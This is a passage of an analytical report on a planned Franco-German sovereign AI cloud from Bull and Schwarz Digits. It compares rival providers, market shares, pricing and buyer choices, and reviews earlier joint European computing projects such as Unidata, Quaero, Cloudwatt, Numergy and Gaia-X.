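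Among European-owned clouds, OVHcloud is probably the most uncomfortable rival for Bull and Schwarz Digits. It has designed and assembled its own water-cooled servers in northern France for about two decades, so it already does alone much of what the two partners plan to do together. In September 2026, OVHcloud's public cloud platform and the basic infrastructure service of Numspot, a smaller French provider, both gained the SecNumCloud qualification, which STACKIT lacks (LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026)).

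Deutsche Telekom comes closest to the plan on AI hardware. In February 2026 it opened the Industrial AI Cloud, a joint project with NVIDIA, at its 10,000-GPU site in Munich.

| Service | Owner | Cloud technology | Scale | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon (US) | Amazon's own | More than 90 services at launch | Open since January |
| Microsoft Sovereign Public and Private Cloud | Microsoft (US) | Microsoft's own | Data centres across Europe, or the customer's site | Open; expanded in October |
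| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini (France) | Microsoft | Several dozen services | Open since October |
| Delos | SAP (Germany) | Microsoft | German public sector only | Due in 2026; full opening unconfirmed |
| S3NS | Thales (France), with Google | Google | A selection of Google's services | Open |
| Industrial AI Cloud | Deutsche Telekom (Germany) | NVIDIA, with SAP software | About 10,000 GPUs | Open since February |
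| OVHcloud | Mainly the Klaba family (France) | Largely open source | Revenue above €1 billion a year | Open |
| Scaleway | The telecoms group iliad (France) | Its own and open source | Smaller than OVHcloud | Open |
| Mistral | Founders and international investors (France) | Its own AI models on NVIDIA chips | 44-megawatt data centre | Models on sale; computing still expanding |
| Planned system | Bull (France) and Schwarz Digits (Germany) | OpenStack, with Bull's AI software | No figure published | STACKIT open; the joint system does not exist |

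Ownership alone doesn't settle whether a service is sovereign. In July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral extended their alliance and promised "sovereign" AI on Microsoft's cloud for very sensitive organisations, including a version that runs disconnected. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, objects that the word has a precise definition in France and that the offer does not meet it. That offer runs a French model on an American cloud, whereas Bull and Schwarz Digits would use a European cloud and leave the choice of model open, so the model may not be European.

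Mistral is also a rival for the SAP part of the plan. In November 2025, France and Germany announced that they intended to form a partnership with Mistral and SAP, according to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025). The two companies would supply public administrations with SAP-style finance software with built-in AI, for example to sort invoices and run audit checks. The four parties aimed to sign a binding agreement by mid-2026 and put selected uses into service between 2026 and 2030. Unlike in the Bull and Schwarz Digits plan, the governments are parties to this project and its likely users.

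### How Bleu and Delos would help each other

Bleu and Delos signed a mutual assistance commitment at the Berlin summit in November 2025, covering crises such as a military conflict or a large cyberattack. According to Verdict, the two would cooperate on detecting an incident early, analysing it, defending against it and repairing the damage. Technical teams in one country would support those in the other, as Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances* describes.

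The two companies signed before they had worked out the details. SAP told the newspaper Handelsblatt that a joint situation centre or backup copies of data at the partner's site were conceivable (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025, *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"*).

If attackers broke into Delos, Bleu could help even without a shared data centre because it runs the same Microsoft software. Its analysts would understand the systems, and they could check their own for the same intruder and send Delos a tested repair. For Bleu to hold backups, a German authority's encrypted files would have to be stored in France, with a legal basis for keeping them there. That would preserve the data, but to restart the authority's applications, Bleu would also need spare servers, matching software versions and a copy of the user accounts.

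The shared technology is also the pact's main weakness, because a flaw in Microsoft's software or an order from Washington could hit both clouds on the same day. Delos therefore signed a separate agreement with Microsoft to keep business running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe (SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft*). TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* describes this agreement, too, as a memorandum of understanding. Microsoft had already promised in April 2025 to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use them in an emergency.

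The German IT company Arvato Systems welcomed the direction of this agreement in *National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025), but warned that a move to Delos would be complex and slow and would not cover all Microsoft services. An authority that waited for sanctions before moving would probably be too late. STACKIT's customers would not need such an agreement for the cloud itself, since STACKIT holds the OpenStack code. But Bull and Schwarz Digits have announced no equivalent mutual aid, and STACKIT has no data centre in France that could take over for its German and Austrian sites.

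### Market shares

Synergy Research Group estimates in *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) that the European cloud market was worth €61 billion in 2024, six times its size in 2017. European providers more than tripled their sales over that period but lost market share. According to heise online's *European cloud market grows*, SAP and Deutsche Telekom led the European providers, each with 2% of the market, or about €1.2 billion, followed by OVHcloud, Telecom Italia and Orange.

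STACKIT is far below that group. Its cloud company's gross result equals about 0.1% of the 2024 market. Its revenue must be higher, but even revenue three times that size would be only a third of one percent of the market. Tenfold growth at STACKIT would barely affect the hyperscalers, though it would certainly affect OVHcloud.

Newer evidence of a shift comes mostly from sellers and surveys. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports that demand for sovereign clouds at T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary, has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. The German software company Nextcloud reports a fivefold rise since Donald Trump's second term began. Neither figure comes with a starting level. In a Gartner survey cited by TechRadar, 61% of chief information officers in Western Europe planned to use local cloud providers more. Such plans don't commit anyone to buying, but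 contracts have started to follow. The Danish railways and several Swiss federal bodies now include sovereignty in their purchasing requirements. Citing a Reuters analysis, The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026) reports that award decisions are beginning to reflect sovereignty too.

Le Monde Informatique still gives the European share as flat at about 15% in November 2026. Public contracts take years to turn into spending, so a change that began in 2025 might not show yet. European providers may also be growing quickly, but only as fast as the hyperscalers, as happened between 2022 and 2024. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026) describes the European alternatives as growing but still a fraction of the Americans' size.

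AI has begun to change the ranking of the world's largest cloud providers. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Europe spent in all of 2024. Amazon's market share fell three percentage points within a year and Google's rose three, while Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. Newcomers can therefore still break into the market, though these two have far more computing capacity than Bull could build in several years.

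### Prices

No like-for-like price comparison is possible for the planned system, because Bull and Schwarz Digits have published no prices for it. Comparing the list prices of existing clouds is also harder than it looks. Providers bundle storage, network traffic and support differently, give large customers discounts and rent out different generations of chips. For AI, a buyer would do better to compare the cost of the finished work:

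*cost per million tokens = hourly price of the GPU ÷ millions of tokens written in that hour*

A GPU that rents for €6 an hour and generates 5,000 tokens per second across all users (both figures are illustrative) would produce 18 million tokens an hour if it were always busy, at €0.33 per million. If it were busy 20% of the time, a million tokens would cost €1.67. At a rival that charges 20% more per hour but keeps its GPUs busy 40% of the time, they would cost €1.00.

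How much the machines are used can therefore matter more than the price of the hardware. This favours the hyperscalers, whose many customers need computing power at different times. The Schwarz Group could help keep STACKIT's machines busy by running forecasts and other non-urgent work at night, when hospitals and offices send few requests.

### What a bank or a ministry might choose

In a joint statement, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI (2025), say that dependence on non-European technology creates risks for confidentiality, availability and control of infrastructure. A buyer's choice depends largely on which of these risks concerns it most and what software it already has.

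A bank that has spent ten years building its systems on Amazon's databases would find it easiest to move to the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, because most of its programs could run there with few changes. DORA allows the bank to use American providers, but the bank must know which outside companies its important functions depend on, consider the risk of relying too much on one of them, and have a tested plan for leaving. The bank might therefore stay with Amazon for daily business and keep an emergency copy of its payment system on OVHcloud or STACKIT.

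Government policy directs French ministries with sensitive data to SecNumCloud services. If a ministry's staff depend on Microsoft's office software, Bleu is the obvious candidate, provided its SecNumCloud qualification covers the services the ministry needs. If the ministry mainly wants servers and storage, OVHcloud would let it avoid relying on Microsoft. A German ministry could keep Microsoft's programs by choosing Delos, which would disrupt staff less than switching to openDesk on STACKIT, though switching would leave the ministry freer afterwards.

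Deutsche Telekom's site suits a manufacturer that needs thousands of GPUs for a few months, for example to simulate a new car. Mistral suits a customer that wants a finished AI assistant and doesn't want to run models itself.

The planned system would appeal most to an organisation that already runs its SAP software on STACKIT and wants AI hosted alongside it under the same contract. Such customers exist, though RISE with SAP has been available on STACKIT only since September. For almost everyone else, at least one rival offers a working substitute today. American companies may also keep access to much of the public market. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the EU's plans for sovereign clouds still leave them a way to take part.

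### Unidata, 1973 to 1975

France and Germany have tried to build computers together before, and the first large attempt ended in a merger that produced the modern Bull. In 1973, the French company CII, Germany's Siemens and Philips of the Netherlands set up Unidata to make a common range of mainframes, the large computers that then handled most corporate and government data processing. IBM dominated the market, and none of the three could afford to compete with it alone. Philips took the smallest machines in the range, while Siemens and CII took the larger ones. Customers were supposed to be able to move between models without rewriting their programs.

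In May 1975, the French government chose instead to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, a French computer maker controlled by the American company Honeywell. France left Unidata by the end of the year, and the alliance collapsed. Philips gave up mainframes. Siemens continued with its own part of the range and later sold large machines made by Fujitsu, which is now a partner of Schwarz Digits.

The main problems were political and commercial, not the computers themselves. CII lost money and depended for its survival on subsidies and orders from the French government, which changed in 1974. The electrical group CGE, one of CII's main shareholders, competed with Siemens in telephone equipment and did not want its rival to grow stronger. French officials also feared that Siemens, the largest of the three partners, would end up in charge. The deal with Honeywell offered the government a French majority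 and proven products.

### Quaero and Theseus

In 2005, French president Jacques Chirac and German chancellor Gerhard Schröder backed Quaero, a joint search project. The press soon called it a European answer to Google, though the companies involved planned something broader, including image, audio and video search, automatic translation and tools for digital archives.

The two countries never agreed on what to build. The French side, led by the electronics company Thomson, wanted multimedia search. German researchers and companies were more interested in software for analysing the meaning of text, and many disliked the idea of copying Google. Germany pulled out at the end of 2006 and started its own programme, Theseus.

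Theseus and Quaero then became research programmes. The European Commission approved up to €120 million of German aid for Theseus in 2007 and €99 million of French aid for Quaero in 2008, about three years after the political announcement. Theseus ended in 2012 and Quaero in 2013. They produced patents, prototypes and trained specialists, but no search engine that the public used.

Even an undivided project would have struggled to compete with Google. Quaero had a total budget of about €200 million over five years, while Google spent $2.8 billion on research and development in 2008 alone. But judging the two programmes only as failed rivals to Google is unfair, because politicians and journalists emphasised that goal more than the engineers did.

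### Cloudwatt and Numergy

In 2012 the French state invested in two competing clouds. It had originally wanted one, called Andromède, with Orange, the defence company Thales and the software company Dassault Systèmes. Dassault fell out with Orange and left. It began preparing a rival project with the telecoms company SFR, then left that too, and Bull took its place.

| | Cloudwatt | Numergy |
|---|---|---|
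| Planned capital | €225 million | €225 million |
| Telecoms company | Orange, 44% | SFR, 47% |
| Technology company | Thales, 22% | Bull, 20% |
| French state | 33% | 33% |
| End | Orange took full control in 2015 and closed it in 2020 | SFR took full control and absorbed it |

Bull's 20% share was €45 million of the planned capital. By 2014, the two clouds each had a few million euros of revenue, far too little to pay for their data centres and engineers.

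Cloudwatt and Numergy started six years after Amazon and offered little more than basic servers and storage, while Amazon was adding databases and developer tools every few weeks. The state split its money and the potential customers between them, and didn't require public bodies to buy from either. Their largest shareholders also had other priorities. Orange, for example, sold its own cloud services to companies, and in 2016 it launched a new public cloud using Huawei technology.

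Numergy is the earlier project most like the present plan, because Bull contributed technical expertise and a partner from another industry, SFR, was to bring in customers. But SFR had not built a cloud for its own use on anything like STACKIT's scale, and Numergy's €225 million is about a fiftieth of the Lübbenau budget. Numergy also needed outside customers quickly because its shareholders would not cover losses for long, whereas the Schwarz Group has covered STACKIT's losses for years.

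### Gaia-X

The German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, presented Gaia-X at his government's Digital Summit in October 2019, and France joined the following year with an equal number of founding members. The founders set up an association that writes rules for cloud services but doesn't rent out servers, although many people had expected a European hyperscaler. Its rules set out common descriptions of cloud services, a way to check providers' statements about themselves, and labels for different degrees of European control.

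Amazon, Microsoft, Google and China's Huawei joined Gaia-X. Supporters of admitting them argued that a standard without the market leaders would be useless. Critics replied that these companies had no interest in rules that would help customers leave them. Scaleway, an early supporter of the project, announced in November 2021 that it would not renew its membership. The hundreds of members had conflicting interests and took a long time to agree on specifications, and European providers did not gain market share in the meantime.

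Gaia-X has had some successes outside the cloud market. Catena-X, a network in which carmakers and their suppliers exchange data on parts, builds on its ideas. Gaia-X also created labels for different levels of sovereignty years before the Commission distinguished such levels in its own purchasing. It has been slow but somewhat useful as a standards body, and it disappointed mostly those who had expected a product.

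Schwarz Digits, OVHcloud, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and eight other companies are now setting up a narrower group, the European Sovereign Tech Industry Alliance (ESTIA), which has no American founding partners. Dassault Systèmes lists a legal definition of "sovereign cloud" among ESTIA's aims. Orange co-owns Bleu and Sopra Steria works with Delos, and both clouds run on Microsoft's technology. The two companies may therefore resist a definition that excludes such clouds, while Schwarz Digits would gain from one.

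### Which of these problems could return?

Conflicting national interests did the most damage to Unidata and Quaero. The present plan is less exposed to them because the two governments have not pooled money or divided up the work. Bull could sell servers to Schwarz Digits as it would to any customer, which requires much less trust than developing a common range of computers. The plan is still vulnerable because the French government owns Bull outright. In 1975 the French government changed CII's partner for reasons that had little to do with the engineering, and a new government after the presidential election in spring 2027 could have other plans for Bull.

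Cloudwatt and Numergy failed for lack of customers, and this is where the plan looks strongest. STACKIT already serves the Schwarz Group and outside customers, and it would survive without the joint product. But these customers buy cloud services and may not pay for racks of the newest accelerators. Lidl, for example, needs tills, stock systems and forecasts, most of which run on ordinary servers. The partners have not publicly named a buyer for the AI system itself, so on that part of the plan they are no further along than Numergy was at its launch.

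The plan also shares some of the vagueness of Quaero and Gaia-X. A "sovereign AI architecture" could mean almost anything, whereas a customer can easily understand a specific offer such as Bull's software in STACKIT's catalogue or an order for 20 racks. People who imagine a European rival to Amazon will be disappointed even if the partners meet their own goals. A first contract would remove most of the vagueness.

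A partner could also lose interest because it has something better elsewhere, as Orange did. Both companies have other partners, and their loose ties make it easy for either to leave. Those loose ties also limit the losses if the plan fails. Cloudwatt's owners had to buy out their partners and move customers before they could close it, whereas Bull and Schwarz Digits could abandon the plan by never placing an order.

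European cooperation has also been more successful than a list of failed projects suggests. One Franco-German success is the JUPITER supercomputer, which Bull built with the Munich company ParTec while Bull was still part of Atos. Both companies knew from the start who would own the machine, where it would stand and how fast it had to be, and the EU and Germany had already committed the money.
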